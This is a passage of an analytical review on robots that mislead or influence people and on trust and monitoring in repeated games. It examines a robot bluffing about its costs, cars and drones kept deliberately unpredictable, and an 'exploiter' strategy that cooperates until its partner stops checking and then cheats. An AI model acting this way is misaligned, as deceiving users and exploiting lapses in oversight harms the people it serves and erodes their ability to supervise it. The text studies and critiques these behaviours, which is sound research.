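- Rational: the person doesn't know the objective, but knows that the robot may try to exploit this.
- Trusting: the person doesn't know the objective, and assumes the robot acts as it would with someone who did.

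The rational and the trusting person both learn from the robot's actions using Bayes' rule. If θ is a possible objective, then:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × chance that a robot with objective θ would act this way

A trusting person and a rational person differ only in how they calculate the last term. The trusting person assumes the robot isn't trying to influence anyone, while the rational person allows that it might be.

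### Three plates instead of four

In Losey and Sadigh's example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Only one of them can carry plates in each round, up to a maximum of two. At the end, each gains one point for every plate on the table, no matter who brought it. For carrying u plates in a round, the robot loses θ_r × u² points and the person loses θ_h × u², where θ_r is 0.2 and θ_h is 0.25.

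Bringing two plates in a round is worth 2 − 4θ_r points to the robot, and bringing one is worth 1 − θ_r. An honest robot therefore brings two plates if θ_r is below 1/3, one if it is between 1/3 and 1, and none if it is above 1. Losey and Sadigh assume that when carrying two plates is worthwhile for both players, the robot carries them. With θ_r at 0.2, an honest robot brings all four plates and scores 4 − 8 × 0.2 = 2.4 points. The person does nothing and scores 4.

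Suppose the robot brings only one plate in the first round. A trusting person concludes that θ_r must be at least 1/3, because an honest robot with a lower θ_r would have brought two. The person then brings two plates in the second round. The robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points and the person gets 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

| Robot's model of the person | Robot's plates in rounds 1 and 2 | Person's plates in rounds 1 and 2 | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
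|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Teachable | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational, Boltzmann prior | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, Boltzmann prior | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational or trusting, uniform prior | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points by misleading the person, who loses 2. The table also ends up one plate short. Together the players get 4.8 points, compared with 6.4 if the robot carries everything and 6 if the person does.

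The last three rows depend on the prior, the person's belief about θ_r before the robot acts. Under the Boltzmann prior, low values are much more likely than high ones, and carrying two plates would be worthwhile for about 96 percent of robots. A trusting person starts out nearly sure that carrying is easy for the robot, but changes their mind completely after seeing it carry one plate, because they don't consider that it might be bluffing.

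A rational person considers that the robot may be bluffing. The robot gets 3 − θ_r points if it brings one plate and leaves two to the person, and 4 − 8θ_r if it carries everything. A robot with θ_r between 1/7 and 1/3 therefore does better by bluffing, if the person believes it. With the Boltzmann prior, about 85 percent of the robots that would bring one plate to a partner who believes them are bluffing. Bringing one plate isn't enough to convince a rational person, so the robot carries everything instead of bluffing.

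Under the uniform prior, θ_r is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.5, and only about 22 percent of those robots are bluffing. The rational person knows this and still carries the plates. Suspicion doesn't protect them, because they know too little about the robot to tell a bluff from a real limitation.

### Why the robot bluffs without an instruction to deceive

Losey and Sadigh turn the game with a trusting person into a Markov decision process whose state includes the person's belief about the robot. The reward depends only on plates and effort, so that belief affects the robot's choices only because it affects what the person will do next.

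In the first round, the robot can bring two plates, one or none. If it brings two, the person leaves the rest of the work to it, and it ends up with 2.4 points. If it brings one, it ends up with 2.8. If it brings none, the person concludes that carrying is very hard for it and brings two plates, which gives the robot 2 points. The robot brings one plate because that earns it the most points. A robot with θ_r at 0.5 would also bring one plate, but in that case the person would form an accurate view of it.

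The designer can remove the incentive to bluff by adding the person's reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the robot's own. In this example, honesty then gives the robot 2.4 + 4w and bluffing gives it 2.8 + 2w, so it stays honest if w is above 0.2.

### Pulling a table away from its goal

Misleading a person doesn't always hurt them. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table toward a goal. Both wanted to get the table close to the goal without pushing hard. The person compared the robot's push with the one they had predicted, and adjusted their estimate of how much the robot disliked effort.

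A robot that planned for a trusting person first pulled the table away from the goal. The person concluded that the robot had little interest in getting it there and took over most of the work. The robot used more total effort than robots that treated the person as fully informed or teachable, but the table ended up closer to the goal, and both the robot's and the person's costs were lower.

The starting conditions probably explain much of the person's gain. Losey and Sadigh deliberately chose cases in which the person underestimated the weight that the robot gave to its effort. That weight averaged 5, while the person's first estimate was between 0.05 and 0.15. Such a person waits for the robot to push harder than it ever will, so even an exaggerated signal helps if it makes clear that the robot won't. In the plate example, by contrast, the bluff leaves a trusting person with an estimate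 of θ_r at least twice its true value.

The simulated robot couldn't tell the person how much it disliked effort, so the results don't show that misleading the person was better than telling them. The robot that pulled the table away could also do worse than the others if the person never updated their estimate, or just assumed that the robot would keep doing what it was doing. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot unsure about its partner should assume that the partner learns quickly, because it will then pull the table away less.

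### Ten people and a pendulum

To see how real people would react, Losey and Sadigh asked 10 volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart by moving the cart with a keyboard. A simulated robot also pushed the cart. In five trials, the robot always pushed to keep the pendulum upright. In another five, it first pushed the wrong way to convince the participant to take over. In those trials, the robot followed a fixed rule based on the trusting model instead of solving the game to choose its actions.

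With the misleading robot, participants were active for more of the time (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of it (p < 0.05). On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the robot's goal at 5.05, compared with 5.45 for the helpful robot. But they rated their agreement that its goal was to keep the pendulum upright at only 3.45, compared with 5.60. Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled people, who felt they understood it but were wrong about its goal.

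The participants may have been less wrong than this suggests. The score for the goal combines two statements. One of them, which is scored in reverse, says that the robot had a different objective from the participant's. Losey and Sadigh say that the robot was also rewarded for getting the participant involved, so anyone who agreed with that statement was partly right. Ten people are also too few to show that both robots were equally easy to understand. The published statistics are compatible with a difference of more than a point in favor of the helpful robot, even though the analysis treated each person's two answers as independent.

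The extra effort may also simply reflect a harder task. When a robot tips the pendulum over, people have to press more keys to catch it, whatever they think the robot is trying to do. A third robot that openly disturbed the pendulum for practice could have separated the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

### Patients who let the robot do the work

Losey and Sadigh's main argument for such behavior comes from rehabilitation, where too much help can slow a patient's recovery. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, writes that patients "slack" when a robot guides their movements, meaning their effort slowly and automatically falls as long as the movement still looks accurate. He knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot that did nothing to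 prevent slacking, and the other used a robot that moved the wrists of passive patients.

Some rehabilitation researchers have also studied ways to influence people without their knowledge. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* proposes that secretly distorting what patients see of their own movements could get them out of old habits. In *Walking Speed Influences the Effects of Implicit Visual Feedback Distortion*, people on a treadmill watched bar graphs of their step lengths. When the researchers secretly distorted the graphs, the walkers changed how symmetrically they stepped without being asked to.

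But a robot can make a patient work harder without hiding anything. In Reinkensmeyer's approach, the patient starts each movement and the robot gives only as much help as the patient needs to succeed at a target rate. Feedback can also increase effort. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011), stroke patients followed a target on a screen with their weaker arm while a robotic exoskeleton helped hold it up. The 13 patients in the analysis supported about half of the arm's weight themselves. When they also had to watch for symbols on the screen, their effort fell by half and their tracking error doubled. Beeps that became faster as the error grew brought both nearly back to normal, and the patients spotted the symbols about as often as before. The beeps increased effort even without the distraction.

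Each of these tasks lasted only two minutes, so the experiment shows an effect on effort but not on recovery. The pendulum study also shows only an effect on effort, and its robot misled people, whereas the beeps gave patients accurate information. The pendulum robot also made the task go worse, which would matter much more if a patient were learning to walk.

### Whether people can agree to be misled

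*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to serve mainly the system's or designer's aims, rather than what users would want on reflection. The plate robot fits this definition. A therapy robot may not, if the patient wants to recover and would be glad to have been pushed. But the designer can't assume that, because some patients would prefer a slower recovery with a robot that doesn't mislead them.

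Consent also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the act, says the ban should not affect physical rehabilitation that follows the law and medical standards, such as explicit consent.

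But a patient who agrees that the robot may bluff becomes the rational person in the model rather than the trusting one, and whether the bluff still works depends on how much they already know about the robot. Disclosure would be easier with the pendulum robot. If people worked harder just because the pendulum was falling, they would probably do the same after a warning, and the robot wouldn't need to mislead them. If they worked harder because they misunderstood the robot's goal, a warning could remove the benefit.

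People may not mind a robot that merely withholds information. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) tested this in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* with 43 people who shared the robot's goal. In one experiment, 13 of them took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks. Some of the robots could lift any block, and others could lift only the small ones. The team gained 0.5 points when both added the same block and lost 0.5 when they didn't. Each tall block earned another 0.1 points.

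Suppose the person starts with a small block. If a strong robot then adds a tall one to show what it can do, the team loses 0.9 points. If both then switch to tall blocks, they gain 0.2 points a round, but a six-block tower has only two rounds left. The team therefore does better if the strong robot uses only small blocks and does not reveal its ability.

Participants scored higher with robots that withheld information about their ability than with robots that showed it. They correctly guessed whether a withholding robot was strong or weak 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 75 percent for robots that showed their ability. They had no clear preference between the two kinds of robot. But nobody had told them which robots were withholding information, so we can't conclude that they would have agreed to it.

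### What people do once they catch on

People can learn to resist a robot's influence without being told about it. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator met a self-driving car 36 times. The car tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them, and at first it often succeeded. By the end, the online participants chose to pass it more often, and the simulator drivers got farther along the road. These drivers had practiced beforehand until they reached expert scores, so they probably weren't just getting better at driving.

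The car operated as if people would respond the same way every time. The trusting person Losey and Sadigh describe has a similar limitation. This person keeps revising their beliefs about the robot's goal but never doubts its sincerity.

The same researchers then tried to make the influence last. Eleven people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone whose goal was to go first. One version always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. Another switched at random between backing off early and late, which kept people unsure whether it was trying to avoid a collision. Over 25 crossings, the unpredictable drone spent less time backing off. Leaving people unsure whether a drone will hit them may be acceptable in a laboratory, but it is hard to defend anywhere else.

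Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested a car that predicted how drivers would adapt to it. Twenty people each met this car 60 times, and it could still slow them down at the end. A car that just added random noise to its movements lost its influence. The drivers found the adaptive car harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. Experience alone may therefore not protect people from a robot that also learns about them.

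These studies measured what people did, but not whether they felt deceived. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) gives some idea of how people react to a trick they can see. The robot teased people while handing them an object, as some ice cream sellers do. People enjoyed this more than an ordinary handover and thought the robot more competent, but they felt less safe and trusted it less, both to do its job and to behave morally. This was a harmless joke in a single session, so someone who finds out that a therapy robot has misled them for weeks may react differently.

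Lost trust can also hurt honest robots. In the plate game with the Boltzmann prior, about 15 percent of the robots that would bring one plate to a believing partner really do find it too hard to carry two. A rational person can't tell them from the bluffers, so they get no help either.

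## What people learn about a robot that acts without explaining itself

A supervisor is surprised the first time the coffee robot drives into a passage that the map shows as blocked, but by the tenth time may not even look up. The supervisor may have become used to it, may have realized that the map is wrong and the passage is open, or may have settled on a false explanation, such as that the robot can climb over boxes.

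Supervisors react with the same calm in all three cases, and the difference shows only when something changes, such as when someone stacks boxes in another corridor. A supervisor who knows that the first passage was clear will expect the robot to avoid the boxes, while one who thinks it can climb may send it straight at them. A supervisor who has only stopped being surprised has learned nothing that helps predict what the robot will do in the second corridor.

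### Surprise that wears off

Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, put the fading surprise from the robot waiter example into a formula. Their inexplicability score, IE, is the explicability score without its minus sign, so a higher score means a stranger plan. If the robot repeats the plan T times, the total is:

IE + γIE + … + γ^(T−1)IE = IE × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

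Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how fast surprise fades. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the first odd trip counts as 20 units of surprise. The second trip then counts as 18 and the third as 16.2, for a total of 54.2. Ten trips add up to about 130 units and fifty to about 199, and the total always stays below 200.

Kulkarni and colleagues also describe 1 − γ as the chance that the person ignores the robot's odd behavior. The formula fits this description if a person who starts to ignore the behavior never notices it again. With γ at 0.9, a customer would have a 39 percent chance of still noticing the tenth detour.

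The total surprise levels off, but the effort needed to avoid it keeps growing. If the expected route takes the robot 6 extra units of effort per trip, it uses 60 units over ten trips to avoid 130 units of surprise, and 300 over fifty trips to avoid 199. A robot planning for 33 or more trips would do better to let people get used to its behavior. Kulkarni and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated delivery task, where an added rule made the robot's plans look sensible but required extra steps. The rule was worthwhile for a single delivery but not for fifty.

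The researchers chose the value of γ rather than estimating it from people's reactions. They also kept the person's model of the robot fixed, so the coffee robot's shortcut would be as surprising on the hundredth morning as on the first. A plan that looks impossible has an infinite score, and nine tenths of infinity is still infinite. A real supervisor who had watched the robot get through the passage that often would have changed their mind about it.

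Some evidence suggests that people grow comfortable with a robot before they can predict it. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), people who worked close to a robot hesitated less and moved more freely alongside it after about 30 minutes. How clearly its movements showed where it was going had no significant effect on their comfort. The robot never failed or suddenly changed how it moved, so they had little reason to regret relaxing.

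In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people can predict a robot's movements better after watching it. According to *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), 50 online participants answered questions about how a robot would move, before and after they watched videos of it. Watching helped, but people still couldn't reliably identify the robot's movements, especially complex ones. Unnatural movements were also harder to predict. Familiarity still made people more comfortable with the robot.

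### What a sighting teaches

An example with invented numbers shows how much the supervisor can learn without an explanation. The supervisor at first thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the passage is clear, a 5 percent chance that boxes block it but the robot can climb over them, and an 85 percent chance that the robot can't get through. If the robot can get through, the supervisor expects it to use the passage on nine trips in ten. If it can't, the supervisor expects it to head there by mistake on one trip in twenty, then turn back and take the long way.

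If the supervisor sees the robot take the long route, the three products in Bayes' rule are 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075. The new chance that the passage is clear is the first product divided by the sum of all three, 0.01 / 0.8225, or 1.2 percent.

| What the supervisor sees | Passage is clear | Robot can climb over the boxes | Robot can't get through |
|---|---|---|---|
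| Nothing yet | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Only that the coffee arrived | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| The robot taking the long route | 1.2% | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| The robot coming out the far side of the passage | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The supervisor learns nothing about the passage from the coffee's arrival, because the robot delivers it in all three cases. Even if the short route succeeded 99 percent of the time and the long route 95 percent, ten successful deliveries would raise the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the passage is clear from 10 percent to only 14 percent. The supervisor would learn more by timing the delivery, because the short route has half as many steps.

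Seeing the robot cross rules out the supervisor's old belief but doesn't show whether the passage is clear or the robot can climb. Ten more crossings would leave the probabilities at 67 percent for a clear passage and 33 percent for a climbing robot, because the supervisor would expect those crossings under either explanation. If the supervisor had started out thinking that a climbing robot was twice as likely as a clear passage, the false explanation would have ended up at 67 percent. To correct it, the supervisor would have to look into the passage, or the robot would have to say that it was clear.

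A demonstration can still replace an explanation when its meaning is clear. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planner that accounts for this. If a door opens only when it is unlocked, someone who sees the robot open it can infer that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't need to say so. The method requires someone to be watching, and they suggest limiting it to simple inferences like this one because an observer may not be able to reason back through a whole plan.

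### Rising trust and an outdated map

The trust-aware planner leaves out this kind of learning. In the model by Zahedi and Sreedharan, an errand can change the supervisor's trust even if nobody watches the robot do it, but it never changes the supervisor's map.

Suppose a supervisor starts at the lowest of the four trust levels, watches the robot take the long route twice, and then does not see it take its first shortcut. In the planner's model, the supervisor's trust is now at the highest level. The robot earned that trust by behaving as if the old map were right, so in the Bayesian example the same supervisor now gives the passage only about a 0.1 percent chance of being clear, down from 10 percent at the start.

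Early compliance can also make a supervisor less willing to accept the first shortcut they see. If the supervisor has never watched a trip before and sees the robot head into the passage, the chance that it can get through is 76 percent by Bayes' rule. After two compliant trips, the chance is only 3.4 percent, because a robot that could use the passage would probably have done so already, and stopping it therefore seems sensible.

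Zahedi and Sreedharan assume the opposite, that a supervisor with more trust is slower to intervene. That could still be right if compliance also convinces the supervisor that the robot rarely makes mistakes. In this example, the supervisor would have to expect a wrong turn on about one trip in 630, instead of one in twenty, before thinking the robot more likely to be right than lost. The trust questionnaire in the 2023 experiment had no question about the map, so the results don't show which effect is stronger in people.

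### Drivers who learn too well

People who can accurately predict a robot's behavior can also take advantage of it. If a self-driving car always gives way, drivers who meet it every day may stop letting it merge. In long-term experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, preserving the car's influence over drivers made the car less predictable. Mun and colleagues designed their 2026 controller, BAIT, to recover some of the drivers' trust.

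BAIT tracks a slowly changing belief, φ, which runs from 0 if the driver thinks the car is assertive to 1 if the driver expects it to give way. It also tracks the driver's faster-changing strategy for weighing progress against safety. The estimate of φ depends partly on a running average that moves a quarter of the way toward the latest evidence each second. If the car pushes in, an average of 0.9 falls to about 0.68 after one second and 0.51 after two.

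The planner then combines two costs:

- Influence cost: 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²
- Trust cost: 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

H is the driver's uncertainty, which is 1 when φ is 0.5 and 0 when the driver is sure either way. At φ = 0.5, the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is 0.93. At φ = 0.9, the influence cost rises to 0.39 and the trust cost falls to 0.20. Influence here means keeping the driver unsure, while trust means letting the driver know what to expect.

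One version of BAIT minimizes only the trust cost and another only the influence cost. An adaptive version can switch between these costs from one merge to the next, using the influence cost if fewer than 60 percent of its last five merges succeeded or if φ is above 0.7. All three versions reject maneuvers that look too risky or unlikely to complete the merge.

Mun and colleagues first ran 30 simulated trials of 20 merges each. They compared BAIT with two game-theoretic baselines, in which the car moves first and expects the driver to make the best response. One baseline treats the driver as unchanging, and the other adds a reward for keeping the driver unsure. They measured how far the driver's car advanced, since a driver who gives way makes less progress. Drivers advanced 1,958 units with the trust version and 1,534 with the influence version, 22 percent less. The adaptive version fell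 between the two. Drivers also advanced farther with the unchanging-driver baseline than with the influence version, which performed about as well as the uncertainty baseline.

In another variant, the car was predictable but assertive, and the simulated drivers advanced 1,963 units. Mun and colleagues conclude that being unpredictable matters more than seeming assertive. However, they programmed each simulated driver to become aggressive after being fairly sure for six seconds what the car would do, even if the driver was sure it would push in. The simulation therefore can't show that real drivers would challenge a car they knew to be assertive.

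In a driving simulator, 30 people then met each version of BAIT 20 times, in varying order. With the trust version, they advanced farther as the merges went on, which suggests they had learned to expect the car to yield. They advanced significantly less with the adaptive version (p < 0.01). Mun and colleagues call the adaptive and influence versions equally effective, but they only failed to find a significant difference between the two (p = 0.811). The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

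| Rating | Trust version | Influence version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to anticipate the car | 6 | not reported | 4 |

People trusted the adaptive car more than the influence version (p = 0.0128), but its median rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale. Mun and colleagues also tested the adaptive version in a small electric vehicle, and a human driver kept yielding to it over ten merges. They did not test another controller in that vehicle for comparison.

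The researchers checked BAIT's estimates of φ against each participant's likely belief, which they inferred afterward from the participant's driving. They didn't ask participants whether they expected the car to give way, and their inference relied on many of the same assumptions as the controller. The close match therefore shows that the method is consistent, but not that its estimates of people's beliefs were accurate.

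### After weeks of use

Twenty merges fit into one session, but an office robot may work with the same people for months. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that engagement and expectations shift as a robot's novelty fades, but that few field studies follow the same people across repeated encounters. In one exception, *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants walked through a museum with a navigation robot once a week for three weeks. In the second and third weeks, the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers and asked whether their views had changed.

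It is easier to measure whether people's opinion of a system has changed than whether they understand it better. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions in every condition, and felt closer to it. They may have learned what it did well or just become used to it. To find out which, researchers could ask people at each session to predict what the system will do in a situation they haven't seen before.

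People can also use a system for a long time and still misunderstand how it works. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that users of companion chatbots may correctly notice that the system adapts to them but wrongly infer that it has changed in a lasting way or has come to care about them. Like the supervisor who thinks the robot climbs over boxes, these users misunderstand the cause of behavior they have observed correctly.

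*Good Vibrations?* (2025) describes an analysis by Najem and colleagues of 500 sessions with AI coding assistants. Users routinely and wrongly assumed that the assistant could open web links, remember earlier sessions or verify that code worked, which led them to delegate too much and check too little. Newer assistants can do some of these things, so whether such a belief is true may change from one version to the next.

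Even watching every step may not help someone who can't interpret what they see. A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) used an AI agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer read every line and thought it looked fine, but admitted to not knowing Go well enough to judge. Other developers also fell back on trusting the agent when they worked in unfamiliar areas.

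### Explaining after the fact

The coffee robot could take the shortcut first and explain afterward: "The passage was clear, so I used it." An apology would be less suitable. *Explanations and trust* (2023) points out that most research on repairing trust deals with apologies, but that unexpected behavior may not be an error. In a similar case from *When Robots Say No*, a robot refuses a command because it is urgently helping a bystander. The user can't see the bystander and may doubt that the robot still shares the team's goals, so the robot may need to explain itself later.

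We can compare the costs by adding explanations to the earlier example in which the robot runs the same errand every morning. Suppose an explanation costs one unit, and the supervisor believes it and remembers it. The total discounted costs from the lowest trust level are then:

| What the robot does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Always takes the long route | 120 |
| Earns trust, then deviates silently | about 98 |
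| Takes the shortcut and explains every morning | 70 |
| Takes the shortcut on the first morning and explains afterward | about 68 |
| Explains before the first trip | 61 |

Explaining afterward costs about 7 units more than explaining in advance, because the supervisor may stop the first trip, but it still costs much less than earning trust and then deviating silently. A single advance explanation is better than silence if it costs less than about 38 units. If the robot had to explain every morning, the limit would be about 3.8 units each time. Kulkarni and colleagues note that a robot that serves different people has to keep repeating itself, and that a full model would have to include how each explanation changes what a person believes.

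An advance message also gives the supervisor a chance to object, a benefit these costs don't include. If someone had closed the passage because of, say, a chemical spill the robot didn't know about, a supervisor who got the explanation only afterward would hear about the shortcut too late to prevent it.

Rosenthal and Carter (2021) studied how explaining a robot's expected behavior to its supervisors affects their trust. They measured trust partly by how willing people were to work on their own task while the robot acted. On this measure, explanations helped counteract the novelty of seeing a new robot in an unknown environment. But a supervisor who turns to their own task sooner doesn't necessarily have a more accurate understanding of the robot, because that also requires the explanation to be true and the supervisor to understand it.

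Zahedi and Sreedharan treat explained and expected plans alike in their model, but ask whether people care which kind they see. People might care, because a robot that takes the expected route shows that it can do the job in a familiar way, while one that explains a shortcut makes a claim the supervisor can check. If the robot says a passage is clear and it is, the supervisor has evidence that the robot's map is better than their own. If the passage is still blocked, they have a reason to doubt whatever the robot tells them next.

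The two kinds of trust might also differ in how well they hold up when the robot later does something unexpected. A supervisor who is used to explanations may take silence as a sign that something is wrong, while one who has only seen the robot take expected routes has no reason to expect an explanation. An experiment could bring two groups to the same trust score, one through compliance with expectations and the other through explanations, and then have the robot take a new shortcut without explaining it. If both groups stopped the robot equally often, a planner could reasonably treat the two kinds of trust as the same.

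## Strategies that cooperate until checking stops

A supervisor who has grown used to a robot tends to watch it less, and a robot with its own goals could wait until then to pursue them. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models a repeated game in which a player cooperates until its partner stops checking every round, then cheats. Under the paper's usual settings, this player scores far lower than an honest one, because a trusting partner still checks occasionally and never again trusts a player it catches cheating. Cheating works better than honesty if the game is short, checks are very rare, or partners forgive quickly.

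### Trust as checking less

Game theorists often measure trust by how much people cooperate. Perret and colleagues object that this confuses trust with one of its effects, and define trust as reduced monitoring instead. A player who trusts a partner no longer spends resources checking what the partner did each time. An observer can measure this in a person or a machine without knowing the internal state of either.

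Two traders who exchange parcels every week can illustrate the game. Each sends either genuine goods or a convincing fake. Genuine goods cost the sender 1 unit and are worth 2 to the receiver, so the payoffs for a round are:

- Both send genuine goods: 1 unit each
- Both send fakes: 0 units each
- Only one sends a fake: 2 units for the cheat and −1 for the honest trader

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A trader gains 1 unit in a round by sending a fake, whatever the partner sends, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, so neither trader knows which round will be the last. If that probability is 98 percent, the game lasts 50 rounds on average.

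Traders can't recognize a fake without testing it, and each test costs 0.25 units. If the harm were obvious, nobody would have to pay to discover it, and a cheat could succeed only once.

The model has five strategies. Two kinds of trader never test anything, and either always cooperate or always defect. A third plays tit-for-tat, which means starting honestly and then copying whatever the partner did last. To do that, this trader has to test every parcel. The other two strategies involve trust:

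- Trust-based cooperation (TUC) starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner has sent three more genuine parcels than fakes, the trader keeps cooperating but tests only a quarter of the parcels, at random. After finding a fake, the trader goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.
- Trust-based defection (TUD) also starts honestly. Once three rounds of cooperation have built trust, the trader sends only fakes.

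### Fifty rounds with an exploiter

Suppose a trusting trader (TUC) plays 50 rounds with an exploiter (TUD). Both are honest in the first three rounds. The exploiter sends fakes from round 4, and the trusting trader's next test happens to fall in round 7, which is the average timing when a quarter of parcels get tested. From round 8 on, both send fakes. The table compares their payoffs with those of two trusting traders playing each other.

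| Rounds | Each of two trusting traders | Trusting trader who meets an exploiter | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4–7 | 3.75 | −4.00 | 8.00 |
| 8–50 | 40.31 | −10.75 | 0.00 |
| Total | 46.31 | −12.50 | 10.25 |

The exploiter gains 4.25 units by cheating over four rounds, then loses about 40 because it has no honest partner for the rest of the game. It still does better than a trader who cheats from the start, who would get 2 units from the same partner. A trader who always cooperated would get 50.

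The trusting trader loses more after discovering the fraud than before, because tit-for-tat requires testing every parcel in case the partner becomes honest again. Those 43 tests cost 10.75 units. If the trader gave up on the partner and sent fakes without testing, the total would be −1.75 instead of −12.5.

### When cheating a trusting partner pays

After gaining trust, the exploiter gets 2 units a round until the next test, which comes after four rounds on average. That adds up to at most about 8 units, however long the game lasts. A trusting trader who stays honest gets about 0.94 units a round until the game ends. Exploiting therefore yields more than staying honest only if seven or fewer rounds remain once trust is established.

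Rarer tests also help the exploiter. With 47 rounds left, it would gain by cheating if the partner tested fewer than about 3.5 percent of parcels. Such a low rate of testing is enough to deter cheating because a single discovery ends all cooperation. The trust boundary for a single delivery involved no threat to future tasks.

That threat depends on the partner never trusting the cheat again, an assumption that Perret and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. If the partner instead resumes trusting after another run of genuine parcels, the exploiter ends up 1 unit ahead, ignoring the cost of its own tests, and can start again. It gains 1 extra unit in each of the four rounds before the test, then loses 3 while restoring cooperation, because both send fakes in the next round, and in the round after that it sends genuine goods but still gets a fake.

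Perret and colleagues expect that a long rebuilding period could make this strategy fail. In this example, a longer period would make the exploiter's gains less frequent but wouldn't remove them, because the exploiter does as well as an honest trader while rebuilding trust. To remove them, the partner would have to test more than a third of parcels or retaliate for longer. The trust-aware coffee robot risked even less by deviating, because one compliant errand restored the trust it lost through an observed deviation.

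But refusing to forgive also punishes honest partners who make mistakes. If each trader accidentally sends a fake 2 percent of the time, two tit-for-tat traders have an 87 percent chance of discovering at least one fake over 50 rounds. For two trusting traders, the chance is about 45 percent, because they miss most of the accidents. Checking less means missing more fakes, which protects cooperation between honest partners but also exposes them to cheats.

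### Which strategies spread

A good payoff against one partner doesn't guarantee that a strategy will become common, because that also depends on who else is playing. Perret and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who copy one another. A player compares payoffs with another player and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^−0.1d)

where d is how much more the other player earns per round. A trusting trader among others like them earns 0.93 units a round, and a lone exploiter among them earns about 0.21. The exploiter would copy one of the others with a probability of only 52 percent, so chance plays a large part. Occasionally a player tries a strategy that nobody else is using. The researchers then calculate how much of the time each strategy has taken over the whole population.

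*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) had already studied the version with parcels and fakes. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a test cost up to about 0.3 units. Tit-for-tat also did well when tests were free, but it declined as their cost rose. At high costs, players who always defect took over. Even then, adding the two trust strategies to the other three increased cooperation.

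Exploiters took over mainly when tests had a moderate cost and trusting players made very few of them, or when the stakes were a thousand times higher and the game lasted only about 20 rounds. Han and colleagues attribute the second result to the gain from betraying a partner, which is so large that a short game leaves too little time to offset it.

The payoffs suggest that exploiters reach this position less directly. Measured in units of the higher stakes, a lone exploiter gets about 11 units from a trusting partner over 20 rounds, while trusting traders get almost 20 from one another, so exploiters should struggle to spread among people who still test. But as long as everyone is honest, traders who never test do slightly better than trusting traders and can gradually replace them. An exploiter gets 37 units from a trader who never tests. Once exploiters are everywhere, a lone trusting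 trader loses about 1 unit to each of them, while exploiters get 3 from each other. If this is right, exploiters spread after occasional testing has disappeared because it seemed a waste of money.

Perret and colleagues extended the analysis to games where cheating is less tempting. Trust-based cooperators were still common, but they did little to increase overall cooperation unless players made mistakes, because players who always cooperated could do well without them. Reducing the rate of checking from 25 to 4 percent increased cooperation in these milder games but decreased it in the prisoner's dilemma.

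These results come from players who copy each other's habits, so they apply more naturally to a market full of buyers and sellers than to one supervisor with one robot. Han and colleagues also fixed the trust threshold and the checking rate instead of letting players adjust them. They gave the exploiter an advantage, though, by assuming that it knows exactly when its partner will start to trust. Real people seem to behave somewhat like the trusting players. In an experiment by Goeschl and Jarke with 152 participants, those who had to pay to monitor a partner monitored less, and mostly in the early rounds.

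### Users and developers of AI systems

In the parcel game, both sides can cheat and both can check, but the relationship between people who use an AI system and the company that develops it is less equal. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this relationship as a repeated game in which users decide whether to adopt a system and how often to check it, while developers decide whether to make it safe.

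The user gains 4 units a round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 units whenever someone uses its system, less 0.5 for making it safe or a penalty for leaving it unsafe. The table shows average payoffs per round over ten rounds when the penalty is 0.1 and the deduction for each check is 0.5. The user's payoff is listed first.

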